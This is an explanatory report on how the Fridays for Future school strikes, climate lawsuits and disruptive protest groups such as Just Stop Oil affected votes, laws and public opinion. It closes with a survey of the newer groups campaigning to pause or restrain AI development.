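*The relationship between the youth-led "Fridays for Future" climate movement and voting* (Fabel, Flückiger and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough attempt to measure the movement's effect on voters. Organisers' crowd counts were patchy and pupils often travelled to rallies in other counties, so the researchers combined the dates and places of 3,906 German climate protests in 2019 with mobile-phone data on daily journeys between counties. If unusually many people travelled from one county to a town with a strike that day, the researchers counted them as likely strikers from their home county.

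They then measured how each county's Green vote changed from one election to the next, using European, state and federal elections between 2019 and 2021. The Greens gained about 0.76 percentage points more in counties where participation was one standard deviation higher, which is roughly a twentieth of their 15.4 per cent average share in the previous elections. Turnout hardly changed, which suggests that people switched to the Greens from other parties.

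Counties with many strikers may also have been turning green for other reasons. National news about heatwaves, for example, could have motivated both pupils and voters in a university town. To address this, Fabel and colleagues used rain on the day of the first global strike, much as the Tea Party study had used rain on Tax Day. Rain that day reduced participation in both that strike and later ones. This method gave a smaller effect of 0.43 points, with a plausible range from almost nothing to 0.85. A simpler version of the test gave 2.3 points, but the range was so wide that the result was not statistically significant. The rain evidence supports an effect but leaves its size uncertain.

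The results for parents are more persuasive. In a poll of 76,563 people, more local protest was associated with more people intending to switch to the Greens, but only among those who lived with children under 18. If heatwaves or a green-minded local culture had caused this, people without children in the same counties should have shifted too. Pupils most likely argued with their parents at home, which gave them more direct access to voters than most movements have.

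Local newspapers also ran more climate articles where protest was stronger. Members of the federal parliament tweeted more about the climate when protests took place in their constituencies, and Green members responded more than twice as strongly as other members.

According to Clean Energy Wire, the research team attributed about 7 per cent of the Greens' vote gains in this period to the strikes. In the European election of May 2019 the party rose from 10.7 to 20.5 per cent, so 7 per cent of that gain would be about 0.7 points. But as with the Tea Party rallies, a comparison between counties misses nationwide effects. The share of Germans who named the environment among the most pressing problems rose from around 10 per cent to almost 60 per cent during 2019, and national television must have contributed a lot to that rise. A drought in 2018 and a grim report from the UN's climate panel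 that October had already made the public more receptive.

The political scientist António Valentim draws on social psychology to argue that protests influence people by repeatedly exposing them to the same message. His paper, announced for a Lisbon seminar in ICS-ULisboa's *Repeated Exposure and Protest Outcomes*, found that the Greens did better in places with strikes, and better still where the strikes were repeated. A separate study by Schürmann found that more strikes in a German legislator's district led the legislator to post more often about the climate on Facebook and to take more part in climate debates, and that repetition increased the effect. Schürmann's study is summarised in Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026). The fund pays for climate protest, so it has a stake in whether protest works.

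Weekly strikes are easier to repeat than a march of a million people. But the German Greens did not keep the votes they had gained, falling back to 11.9 per cent in the 2024 European election. Their losses were heaviest among voters under 25, the age group that had marched.

### The 2019 climate law and the European Green Deal

Germany's Federal Climate Change Act of 12 December 2019 required emissions to fall by at least 55 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030. The strikers cannot take credit for that target, which the government had already included in a 2016 plan. The governing parties had also promised a climate law in their coalition agreement of March 2018, five months before Thunberg began her school strike.

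The strikes more plausibly influenced the parts that were new. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021) records that in 2019 the government replaced its 2016 long-term target, an emissions cut of 80 to 95 per cent by 2050, with net zero by 2050. Chancellor Angela Merkel said that summer that the seriousness of Thunberg and other young people had made her government act more resolutely. Politicians like to flatter young people, but Merkel had little reason to suggest that schoolchildren had pushed her.

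Angela Merkel's cabinet announced its climate package on 20 September 2019, while 1.4 million people, by the organisers' count, marched in Germany. The package proposed a carbon price of 10 euros a tonne. The Greens sat in enough state governments to hold up parts of the package in the upper house of parliament, and they got the price raised to 25 euros. The strikes probably helped most here, by making the Greens popular when they had something to bargain over.

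The European Green Deal, the EU's programme for reaching net zero by 2050, has a similar story. The European Commission proposed the 2050 goal in November 2018, when the strikes were still small. Green parties then did unusually well in the European elections of May 2019 in Belgium, Germany, Finland, France and Luxembourg, according to *Social tipping processes for sustainability* (2020). Ursula von der Leyen, who needed the new parliament's approval to become president of the Commission, promised a Green Deal within her first 100 days. She won in July by nine votes, although the Greens voted against her. She would probably have proposed a climate programme without the strikes, but they help explain why she made it her first big promise.

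### Neubauer v. Germany

Luisa Neubauer, the best-known organiser of the German strikes, was one of nine young people who challenged the 2019 law in the Federal Constitutional Court. Several lived on islands or near the coast. Greenpeace and the environmental group Germanwatch supported their complaint, which the court decided together with three others, including one from people in Bangladesh and Nepal. An article on the political science blog The Loop mentions the ruling among developments that followed the strikes. But the first of the four complaints has a case number from 2018, so that lawsuit began before the strikes became large in Germany.

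The complainants mainly argued that the state's targets were too weak to meet its duty to protect life and health. The court accepted that this duty covers climate change, but rejected the claim because parliament has broad freedom to decide how to protect people and a law that aimed for net zero was not plainly inadequate. The court also found that the two environmental associations had no right to sue.

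The complainants won instead on the basis of their right to freedom. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for a very long time, so limiting warming means limiting the total amount a country can ever emit. Almost everything people do still causes emissions, so if people now use up most of that total, the state will later have to severely restrict travel, heating and much else. Those restrictions will fall on people who are young today.

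An example with round numbers shows why the timing of emissions cuts matters. Suppose a country may emit only eight more years' worth of its current emissions. If it cuts in a straight line, it has 16 years to reach zero. If it cuts in a straight line to half its current level over ten years, it uses seven and a half of those eight years' worth and must then go from half to zero in two years.

The German Advisory Council on the Environment, a body of scientists, had calculated a remaining carbon budget for Germany. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021), the emissions that the law allowed would largely use up this budget by 2030. The court thought the budget too uncertain to use as an exact limit, so it left the 55 per cent target in place. It objected that, for the years after 2030, the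 law only required the government to set new limits once, in 2025. The court ruled that the law irreversibly shifted the heaviest cuts to after 2030 and violated the young complainants' freedoms. It gave parliament until the end of 2022 to say how emissions would fall after 2030. It also ruled that Germany could not excuse itself by pointing to other countries' emissions.

The court published its decision on 29 April 2021. Within two weeks the cabinet agreed to cut emissions by 65 per cent by 2030 and 88 per cent by 2040, and to reach net zero in 2045 instead of 2050. Parliament passed the changes in June. The court had not asked for a stricter 2030 target, but the government faced an election that September, with the Greens leading some polls. The EU had also recently raised its own target, which would have forced Germany to do more anyway. The ruling mainly brought the change forward and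 made it very hard for other parties to oppose.

The court has not extended the principle very far. Clean Energy Wire's *Constitutional court declines to accept climate cases against state legislatures* reports that the court refused to hear eleven later complaints, mostly from minors and young adults, against the climate laws of individual German states. The argument depends on a fixed emissions budget that one generation can use up before the next. Campaigners for limits on AI also speak for young and unborn people, but they have no comparable quantity to cite in court.

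### Juliana and Held

Young people lost one climate lawsuit in American courts and won another. In 2015, 21 plaintiffs aged 8 to 19 sued the federal government in Oregon with the help of Our Children's Trust, a non-profit law firm. In *Juliana v. United States*, they argued that the government had violated their constitutional rights to life, liberty and property by promoting fossil fuels for decades while knowing the danger. They asked the court to order a national plan to cut emissions.

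The case never reached trial. In January 2020 a federal appeals court accepted that climate change was harming the young people and that the government had contributed to it. But two of the three judges held that designing and supervising a national energy plan was a job for Congress and the president. The plaintiffs narrowed their request, but the appeals court ordered the case dismissed in 2024, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it in March 2025.

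Our Children's Trust also represented 16 young people in *Held v. Montana*, filed in 2020. Montana's constitution guarantees a right to "a clean and healthful environment", which the federal constitution does not mention. The plaintiffs could also challenge a specific law, which barred state agencies from considering greenhouse gas emissions when reviewing projects such as coal mines. In June 2023 the young people testified about wildfire smoke and shrinking rivers. Judge Kathy Seeley ruled for them that August, and the state's supreme court upheld her decision by six votes to one in December 2024.

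The two results differ more because of what the plaintiffs asked for than because of the evidence, which the judges in both cases largely accepted. Courts often strike down laws but rarely set a country's energy policy. The German complainants asked for a lot and won only a modest order to complete an unfinished law, but that was enough because politicians wanted to go further. Montana's politicians did not, and in 2025 the state legislature rewrote the environmental review rules to limit how far agencies had to consider emissions. So far, the Montana victory has changed what officials must review more than what they allow companies to build.

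### The Pacific students and the World Court

In 2019, 27 law students at the University of the South Pacific in Vanuatu wanted the UN General Assembly to ask the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, what international law requires states to do about climate change. Only states can bring cases to the court, and a state usually has to accept the court's authority before another can sue it. But the General Assembly can ask the court for an advisory opinion on a legal question.

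They formed a group, Pacific Islands Students Fighting Climate Change, and wrote to governments in the region. Vanuatu, which could lose much of its inhabited coast to rising seas and storms, took up the proposal in 2021 and spent the next year and a half gathering support from other countries. In March 2023 the General Assembly adopted the request without a vote. Like ICAN, which had used the same assembly to bypass the nuclear-armed states, the students needed a government willing to put their text forward.

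The judges gave their unanimous opinion on 23 July 2025. They concluded that all states, including those outside the climate treaties, have a legal duty to prevent significant harm to the climate. They treated 1.5 °C as the main temperature goal. A state that fails to control emissions, including by licensing or subsidising fossil fuel producers, could be breaking the law and might owe reparations to states it has harmed.

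Advisory opinions are not binding, and no court can make the United States or China pay. The opinion will matter mostly in national courts, where judges can cite it when they interpret their own laws. The students obtained it with very few people and no mass protest because they found a question that most governments were willing to ask, though governments may be much less willing to act on the answer.

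### Why the strikes shrank

*Protesting for the Future in Pandemic Contexts* describes how the pandemic "abruptly punctured" the wave of 2019, when the movement was at its height. Authorities banned gatherings, news coverage moved to the virus, and pupils whose schools were closed could not strike. By their own count, the German organisers' largest strike of the year drew 1.4 million people in September 2019, 620,000 in September 2021, two days before the federal election, and 250,000 in September 2023.

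By then other crises were drawing attention away from the strikes. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 raised energy prices, and German voters began to worry more about heating bills than about emissions. Many of the pupils who had started the strikes had left school. Other climate groups had taken up more confrontational tactics, like those Extinction Rebellion used in London in 2019, and got much of the press coverage.

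The split over Gaza came after most of this decline. In October 2023, after Hamas attacked Israel and Israel began its war in Gaza, Thunberg posted in support of Gaza. The movement's international Instagram account then accused Western media of brainwashing people into supporting Israel. The German branch publicly distanced itself and has largely acted separately from the international movement since. At a climate march in Amsterdam that November, a man took the microphone from Thunberg and said he had come for a climate demonstration. In 2026, *1903*, a page on the international movement's website, listed a flotilla to Gaza among its actions.

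The German count for September 2024 was about 75,000, less than a third of the previous year's. The split may have caused some of that fall, since it lost the movement allies and gave reporters a different story to write. Jeffrey Heninger's advice that activists avoid positions on unrelated issues fits this case better than most. But turnout had already fallen by more than four fifths before October 2023, so the split cannot be the main cause.

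Hot weather has not brought the crowds back either. Austria's strike on 16 October 2026 followed a summer of record heat and drew about 10,000 people in Vienna, according to the organisers' figure in News.at's *"Fridays For Future"-Klimastreik nach Rekordhitze* (2026). Researchers had counted 30,000 there in September 2019. In Germany, Fridays for Future's *Klimastreik 13.11.2026* (2026) called a strike after a summer in which, it claimed, heat had killed 16,000 people in the country. Tens of thousands took part in about 70 places, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Klimabewegung Fridays for Future mobilisiert bundesweit Zehntausende* (2026). In Hamburg 3,000 people took part, and Böhm (2026), in *Klimastreiks in Hamburg und Bremen*, noted that earlier strikes had been larger. A trigger event seems to need a movement that is ready for it, as the responses to Chernobyl in Germany and France showed.

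Meanwhile, governments loosened climate rules. In 2024 the German parliament changed the climate law so that transport, buildings and other sectors no longer had to meet their own binding yearly limits. Lower emissions in one sector can now make up for excess emissions in another. Late in 2025 the EU's governments and parliament agreed to cut emissions by 90 per cent by 2040, but they allowed countries to count some cuts paid for abroad and postponed a carbon price on heating and motor fuel until 2028.

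The strikes did not directly cause this backlash, which owes more to the costs that climate policy began to impose on people, above all through a 2023 German law on replacing gas and oil boilers. A Green minister had proposed the law, and it made his party very unpopular. But the pupils had won support for a goal when few households were paying for it. In their April 2019 paper, they also demanded that the costs be fair to lower-income people, but that demand got far less attention than the target dates.

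The goal of net zero by 2045 has lasted better than the rules. In March 2025 Germany's parliament changed the constitution to allow 500 billion euros of borrowing for infrastructure. The Greens, whose votes the other parties needed for a two-thirds majority, had 100 billion of it set aside for climate spending and got the 2045 goal written into the amendment.

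## Road blockades and other disruptive climate protest

The school strikes rarely stopped other people from getting to work, but Extinction Rebellion, a British group that launched in autumn 2018, set out to do so. Three smaller groups in Britain and Germany followed it. The four groups got more press coverage than much larger, quieter marches, but most of the public came to dislike them. Britain also passed new laws against their methods. Researchers still disagree about whether the blockades hurt the climate cause or made other climate groups more popular.

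### Four groups

Extinction Rebellion wanted the British government to declare a climate emergency, cut net emissions to zero by 2025 and let a citizens' assembly, a randomly chosen panel of the public, decide how. In April 2019 its supporters occupied Oxford Circus, Waterloo Bridge and other parts of central London for more than a week. Police arrested more than 1,000 people, from students to pensioners, and about 1,800 during a second round of protests that October. The group had planned for mass arrests, and according to EBSCO's entry on it, Roger Hallam, one of its founders, thought they were essential because they proved that members were committed. Bertrand Russell's Committee of 100 had tried a similar tactic in 1961.

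Insulate Britain began sitting down on the M25, the motorway around London, in September 2021. It had far fewer members, many of them middle-aged or retired, and a narrower demand. It wanted the government to pay to insulate all social housing by 2025 and every home by 2030. That November the High Court jailed nine members for breaking an order to stay off the motorway.

Just Stop Oil, which began in 2022, asked the government to stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects. Waging Nonviolence (2023) says the group started by occupying oil depots and blocking fuel trucks, which put direct pressure on the industry. It became famous for other protests, including one in October 2022 in which two supporters aged 20 and 21 threw soup at Van Gogh's *Sunflowers*, which was behind glass. Others interrupted Wimbledon, cricket matches and traffic. By Just Stop Oil's own count, police arrested its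 supporters about 3,300 times in three years.

Germany's Last Generation grew out of a 2021 hunger strike in Berlin. From January 2022 its members glued their hands to roads. Its demands were surprisingly mild. It first called for a law to stop supermarkets throwing away edible food, then for a motorway speed limit and cheap public transport.

### The 3.5 per cent rule

Extinction Rebellion's founders took their strategy from political science. After publishing a book with Maria Stephan, Erica Chenoweth noticed that every nonviolent campaign in their data that mobilised at least 3.5 per cent of the population had won, and said so in a 2013 TED talk. Extinction Rebellion wrote on its American website that once a movement reached this level, governments "inevitably concede or collapse under the pressure". In Britain, 3.5 per cent is about 2.3 million people.

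*Social movements and the (mis)use of research* (Matthews, 2020) re-examined the data, which covers 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. All of them aimed to overthrow a government, end an occupation or secede from a state. None of the nonviolent campaigns were from Britain, the United States, France, Italy, Australia or New Zealand. Matthews belonged to Extinction Rebellion and wanted it to succeed.

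The reasons large crowds bring down dictators also apply poorly to elected governments. An autocrat falls when soldiers and officials stop obeying, and a huge peaceful crowd gives them a reason to stop. An elected government does not need its police to fire on a crowd, because it can adopt part of the demand, offer the protest leaders a consultation or wait for the next election.

Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, calls the 3.5 per cent figure a description of past campaigns, not a prescription. Most successful nonviolent movements never reached it, and one in Bahrain failed after mobilising more than 6 per cent of the population. Rupert Read, an Extinction Rebellion spokesman, made perhaps the best criticism when he argued that the campaigns that passed 3.5 per cent did so as a by-product of trying to win over the whole country.

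One democracy, New Zealand, reached 3.5 per cent of its population in September 2019, when an estimated 170,000 people joined the climate strike. Parliament passed a net-zero law six weeks later, almost unanimously, but the government had introduced the bill in May. Extinction Rebellion never came close in Britain. Its "Big One" in April 2023 drew 30,000 people, according to Novara Media's *Goodbye to Just Stop Oil. Or Is It?* (2025), and it would have needed nearly eighty times as many to reach 3.5 per cent.

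Matthews thinks the rule did practical harm by steering activists towards mass disruption in capital cities and away from lobbying or blockading coal mines. He cites a parallel from the 1980s, when American students campaigning for divestment from South Africa built replica shantytowns on their campuses. The idea spread quickly because it got into the news, but colleges with shantytowns divested more slowly than those without them. The rule is still popular. An organiser quoted in Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) said it had become "kind of a golden rule".

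### What experiments found

Matthew Feinberg became interested in disruptive protest when demonstrators blocked his way across the Berkeley campus and he found it hard to sympathise with them, though he agreed with their cause. He, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff ran the six experiments in *The activist's dilemma* (2020), which had 3,399 participants in total, according to Psyciencia. Americans recruited online read about either a moderate protest or an extreme one, which was very disruptive or harmful to others. The causes included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump.

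In all six experiments, people supported the movement less when its protests were extreme. They thought the protesters had behaved immorally, felt less connected to them and identified with them less. Their own politics made little difference. Conservatives, for example, disliked anti-abortion activists who blocked the entrance to a clinic. In five of the six experiments, participants also supported the cause itself less.

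Activists face a dilemma because the protests that get attention are the ones that lose support, and many do not know this. In a pilot study of 121 activists, described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, all but seven were at least somewhat willing to take extreme action, and they generally expected it to make their cause more popular.

Two years later Willer and Feinberg co-authored a paper that tested the radical flank effect and seems to point the other way. The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term after studying donations to seven American civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970. He found that white donors gave more to the moderate organisations when the radical ones were most active (Waging Nonviolence (2022)). His data could not show whether radical activity caused the increase in donations, since radicals may also turn to drastic methods because moderates are getting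 all the attention.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, avoided that problem by inventing the groups. Their two experiments had 2,772 participants, about 1,100 in the first, on animal rights, and 1,650 in the second, on climate. Each participant read about two organisations in the same movement. The first organisation was randomly given a moderate or radical goal and peaceful or radical tactics. The second was a moderate group, described the same way to everyone.

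Radical tactics by one group increased support for a more moderate one. Average support for the moderate animal rights group rose from 5.01 to 5.25, and for the moderate climate group from 69.3 to 73.2 on a different scale. Both effects are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). Participants were also slightly more willing to sign the moderate climate group's petitions or attend its events. They saw it as less radical by comparison and identified with it more. A radical goal, such as ending all fossil fuel use within a year, had almost no effect on support for the moderate group.

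In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99, a drop about four times as large as the moderate group's gain. A radical goal reduced the radical group's support even more, from 4.46 to 2.53.

The tactics in these experiments were harsher than anything Extinction Rebellion did. The fictional activists threw stones at cars or poured animal blood on the street, and some advocated violence. Participants also read about the two groups one after the other, which makes a contrast more likely. Simpson and his co-authors concede this, and add that the effect could reverse if opponents persuade the public that the two groups are really one.

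### The motorway blockade of November 2022

Markus Ostarek and colleagues at Social Change Lab tested for the radical flank effect in a real protest. From 7 to 11 November 2022, Just Stop Oil supporters climbed the gantries over the M25 and forced police to stop traffic. The researchers knew the dates in advance, so they had YouGov survey a nationally representative sample on 4 November and the same people again from 14 November. Of the 1,741 people who answered the first survey, 1,415 answered the second.

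Support for Friends of the Earth, a large and moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. Each one-point increase in a person's awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with a rise of 0.09 points in their support for Friends of the Earth and 0.14 points in their identification with it.

These figures suggest that the blockade caused only part of the rise. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil increased by 0.21 points. Multiplying that by 0.09 gives about 0.02 points of extra support, a third of the increase of 0.06. The United Nations climate conference COP27 was meeting in Egypt at the same time and may explain much of the rest. People who follow the news closely could also have learned more about both groups that fortnight. The survey asked about the two groups one after the other, which may have sharpened the contrast. Social Change Lab's founder had worked for Extinction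 Rebellion, but the team registered its analysis in advance and published its data.

Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was linked to slightly lower support for climate policies, but the link was too weak to distinguish from chance. There were also signs of polarisation, as people who already disliked Friends of the Earth became a little less supportive of climate policies and people who admired it became a little more supportive.

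### Where the studies conflict

Most of the apparent conflict between these studies arises because they measured the popularity of different groups. Disruptive protesters make themselves unpopular, but they can also make other groups in the same movement look better.

The studies disagree about whether disruptive protest reduces support for the cause. Feinberg and his co-authors found that it did in five of six experiments, but Simpson and his co-authors found no drop in support for climate policy. Later work found no drop either. Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 Britons, in which blockades and spray paint harmed the activists' image but not support for climate action. Philippe Joly's survey experiment in Berlin had the same result for obstructive protest.

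One likely reason is that most people already have a view about climate change, and road blockades do not change it. In 2023, after more than a year of Just Stop Oil protests, 82 per cent of Britons still called climate change an important issue. Disruptive protest could do more damage to a newer cause that people know mainly through its protesters.

In notes on *Feinberg et al., 2020*, Ozden also objects that every participant in the experiments read about a protest, whether moderate or extreme. Outside the laboratory, a moderate protest may get no coverage, so an extreme one could persuade more people in total even if it is less persuasive per reader. This is a good argument about attention, but it only applies if the coverage is about the issue.

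### Did coverage reach the demand?

Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, examined three years of British newspaper coverage. Just Stop Oil received much more coverage than Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth. In April 2023 its small actions overshadowed the Big One, a protest with a crowd at least a hundred times larger than at any Just Stop Oil protest.

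Most of the coverage was about crime and disorder. Only about 14 per cent of the articles mentioned oil and gas licences, and nearly a third of the *Daily Mail*'s articles used the word "eco-zealots". Even the friendlier *Guardian* stated the demand clearly in 19 of 27 articles in April 2022 but in only two of 34 in June 2023. In a small survey that July, 83 per cent of 250 people had heard of the group, but only 17 people could say roughly what it wanted. The sample was not representative, but only a large error would change the conclusion. In a larger poll, 16 per cent of the public viewed the group favourably.

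The protests did draw attention to licensing. Articles mentioning oil or gas licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 that August, following a rise in articles about Just Stop Oil. But in the months when the group got the most coverage, coverage of licensing did not increase, because reporters were writing about the protesters.

### Net zero, insulation and oil licences

In June 2019, Britain became the first large economy to make net zero by 2050 a legal requirement. Extinction Rebellion's supporters often credit the group with the law, which came two months after it occupied central London, but the government had asked its official advisers, the Climate Change Committee, to review the target in October 2018, before the group had blocked any bridges. The committee recommended 2050, and Theresa May, who was about to leave office as prime minister, wanted a legacy.

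The protests probably made the law quicker and easier to pass. Parliament declared a climate emergency within a week of the April occupation. Sam Nadel of Social Change Lab wrote in the Big Issue that searches for phrases such as "climate emergency" rose by 2,000 per cent in 2019, with peaks around acts of civil disobedience. The increase was from a low base, since few people had used the phrase before. The school strikes were growing in the same months, so nobody can cleanly separate their effect from that of the protests. The 2025 target never came near adoption.

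Insulate Britain announced in early 2022 that it had failed. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab argues in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that the group greatly raised the profile of home insulation, and that moderate groups then won real policy changes. The government did announce a £1 billion insulation scheme in November 2022. But by then Russia's invasion of Ukraine had sent gas bills to record levels, and the government was spending far more than £1 billion on subsidising them, so it would have had good reason to insulate homes even without the M25 blockades.

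Just Stop Oil has the strongest claim to success, at least on paper. Labour promised in 2023 to issue no new North Sea oil and gas licences and won the 2024 election, and in March 2025 Just Stop Oil declared that it had achieved its demand. But Labour's policy drew partly on the International Energy Agency's 2021 conclusion that the world could reach net zero without new oil and gas fields. In November 2025 the government confirmed the ban on licences for new fields but allowed some drilling next to existing ones.

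The group also gave its opponents a label to use against Labour. Grant Shapps, the Conservative energy secretary, called Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil" while defending new licences. In May 2023 more people supported a ban on licences than opposed it. By July the balance had reversed, mainly because Conservative voters had changed their minds, and by February 2025 it had returned to roughly where it started. Berglund et al. attribute the swing to the government's arguments about Russian gas, since few people knew what Just Stop Oil was demanding. This slightly understates the group's role, because ministers were using its name to make those arguments. Berglund et al. conclude that it is impossible to say whether the parties would have taken the same positions without the protests.

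### New laws and prison sentences

Disruptive climate protest backfired most clearly by prompting stricter protest laws. The government introduced the Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Bill in March 2021, partly in response to Extinction Rebellion. It became law in 2022 and set a maximum of ten years in prison for causing a public nuisance. While the bill was still in Parliament, and within weeks of Insulate Britain's first blockades, ministers proposed adding new offences such as "locking on" (attaching oneself to an object or another person to cause disruption), and named the protesters as their reason. The House of Lords voted these offences down in January 2022, but the government brought them back in what became the Public Order Act 2023. The timing and the ministers' stated reason are better evidence that the protests led to the new offences than exists for any of the policy gains.

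But the blockades were only one cause of the tougher laws. The government had wanted tougher rules before Insulate Britain existed, and in February 2022, before Just Stop Oil became known, 63 per cent of the public backed provisions against tactics such as blocking roads. Many other countries were tightening their laws too.

In July 2024 a judge sentenced Hallam to five years in prison and four others, aged between 22 and 58, to four years each for planning the M25 blockade on a video call. In March 2025 the Court of Appeal cut Hallam's sentence to four years and shortened those of the other four planners, but it upheld the sentences of the two who had thrown the soup. Just Stop Oil has since reported that some other M25 defendants avoided prison.

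The public was less punitive towards disruptive protesters in general than towards Just Stop Oil. In a 2023 survey, only 29 per cent chose prison for a nonviolent protest such as blocking a road. In a 2024 survey, a majority welcomed the sentences given to Just Stop Oil members. The new offences apply to every protester in England and Wales, including people who have never blocked a road.

### Germany's response

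German courts mostly fined Last Generation's members, but Bavaria held some in preventive detention for up to 30 days to stop them blocking roads again. In May 2023 police raided members' homes in several states. A year later prosecutors in Brandenburg charged five people with forming a criminal organisation, an offence more often associated with gangs.

The polling organisation More in Common found that the share of Germans who broadly supported the climate movement halved from 68 per cent in 2021 to 34 per cent in 2023. Last Generation's blockades began between the two surveys, but so did the jump in energy prices and the row over replacing gas boilers. If the small effects in the experiments are any guide, the fall is too large for the blockades alone to explain. *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience*, a study of Germany published in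 2024, found that concern about the climate rose after earlier strikes and civil disobedience by Fridays for Future, Extinction Rebellion and the anti-coal group Ende Gelände. It did not cover Last Generation.

*Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) looks for a radical flank effect in German news. It uses a language model, checked against human readers, to classify attitudes to Fridays for Future in 2,376 articles and 225,121 reader comments from eight outlets. To separate Last Generation's influence from other changes, it compares the effect of coverage of Last Generation with that of coverage of Fridays for Future.

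In the month after heavy coverage of Last Generation, articles became more favourable to Fridays for Future, and so did comments in left-leaning outlets. Comments in right-leaning outlets became more hostile. The gains did not last. Commenters are not typical readers, but the pattern fits the polarisation that Social Change Lab suspected in Britain. A radical flank seems to give moderates a short-lived boost among people already on their side.

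### Where the groups are now

Just Stop Oil held its last protest on 26 April 2025 and now mainly supports members who are in court or prison. Last Generation has renamed itself New Generation, which Climate Matters' *How (radical) protest affects publics* treats as an attempt to escape its old image. Extinction Rebellion changed course earlier, turning at the start of 2023 to larger protests with less risk of arrest. Novara Media points out that it could do so because Just Stop Oil, which shared many of its members, was still willing to go to jail. Extinction Rebellion still campaigns, and in 2026 it also joined marches about AI.

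## The groups campaigning to pause or restrain AI

Most of the groups campaigning to pause or restrain AI are only a year or two old. They agree that the companies building the most advanced systems should not decide alone how fast to develop them, but they ask for different things. PauseAI, one of the oldest, drew about 1,000 people to its largest rally so far. On 5 December 2026, Extinction Rebellion helped lead several hundred people through central London in a march about AI.

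### What each group asks for

Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI in 2023 as an online chat group, and it now has national branches in more than 15 countries. It wants a binding treaty that halts the training of the most capable general-purpose systems until people know how to keep them under control, with inspections and a permanent body to enforce it. The treaty matters because a pause in one country could hand the lead to another, and "West pauses, China wins" is one of the misreadings PauseAI most fears. PauseAI US, a separate organisation with its own leaders, also campaigns for a treaty but concentrates on Congress.

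Stop AI, which activists in the San Francisco area founded in 2024, wants a permanent ban. Its members argue that a pause "until it is safe" makes no sense because nobody could ever prove that a machine much cleverer than people will stay safe.

Vael Gates founded Humans in Control in January 2026. Its long-term goal is a verifiable international agreement barring companies and countries from developing superintelligent AI without strong scientific evidence that people can control it. The group is building volunteer teams in the states that vote early in the 2028 presidential primaries, and hopes the next president will act on AI early in 2029.

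Irreplaceable launched in August 2026 with the slogan "Freeze AI Now". Its founders include climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions, according to KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026). Irreplaceable says it will win "a say", meaning public control over how companies use AI; "a stake", meaning an economy that works for everyone; and "a slowdown", which would prevent systems that threaten human existence. Only the slowdown resembles what PauseAI wants. Although the slogan calls for a freeze now, Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* aims for binding federal rules by 1 January 2030, more than three years after the launch.

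In Britain, Pull the Plug wants citizens' assemblies with legal force to decide how companies develop AI. Encode campaigns for state and federal safety laws, which would regulate the companies without stopping them.

| Group | Demand | Main target | Role of students |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Pause by treaty | Governments and company heads | Adult-led, with many young marchers |
| PauseAI US | Pause by treaty | Congress | Adult-led |
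| Stop AI | Permanent ban | AI companies and governments | Adult-led |
| Irreplaceable | Freeze, then federal law | Congress | Adult-led, with campus walkouts |
| Humans in Control | Verifiable international agreement | 2028 presidential candidates | Adult-led, recruiting students |
| Pull the Plug | Binding citizens' assemblies | British government | Adult-led, with a student bloc on marches |
| Encode | State and federal safety laws | Legislators | Founded by a 15-year-old |

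Encode is the only one of the seven groups that began among students. Sneha Revanur started it in 2020 as Encode Justice, a network of teenagers who opposed the use of algorithms in criminal courts, and it later hired lobbyists and lawyers. The other groups mostly want students as volunteers. Humans in Control has asked students to help build a campus programme, and Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* describes schoolchildren campaigning alongside scientists, artists and housing activists. Most of the students who have risked arrest over AI did so with the Sunrise Movement, which campaigns mainly on climate.

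The groups also differ over when a pause should end. The organisers of *Taking Collective Action to Shape AI Policy*, a workshop at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked for a pause until there is "a plan" for safety, public oversight and shared benefits. Congress could produce a plan within months. PauseAI's condition is much harder to meet, because nobody knows when, or whether, researchers will be able to show that they can control a superintelligent system. A campaign that unites both groups behind the word "freeze" could split over the first serious offer from Congress, as the Clamshell Alliance split over a legal rally at Seabrook.

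### From two people to a thousand

PauseAI's British branch held its first protest in 2023, outside the London office of the AI company Google DeepMind. Alistair Stewart organised it and Joseph Miller joined him. "There were just the two of us," Miller, who now directs the branch, told Foot (2026) in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*. Two years later, a protest in London drew only a few dozen people.

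On 28 February 2026, PauseAI and Pull the Plug led a march from OpenAI's London office to those of Google and Meta. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 marchers and called it the largest protest ever held specifically about AI. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'*, a reporter's first-hand account, estimates 300 at the peak. Pull the Plug put the total at 500, including people who came only to the discussion afterwards. The two groups brought roughly equal numbers, so perhaps 150 people came to call for a pause.

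The other marchers had a wide range of worries. Some were illustrators who feared that AI would replace them, and many talked about data centres and water. A dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon over military uses of Anthropic's models was widely covered in the American news that week, but the marchers the reporter asked had not been following it, so the organisers had evidently reached people who do not read AI news.

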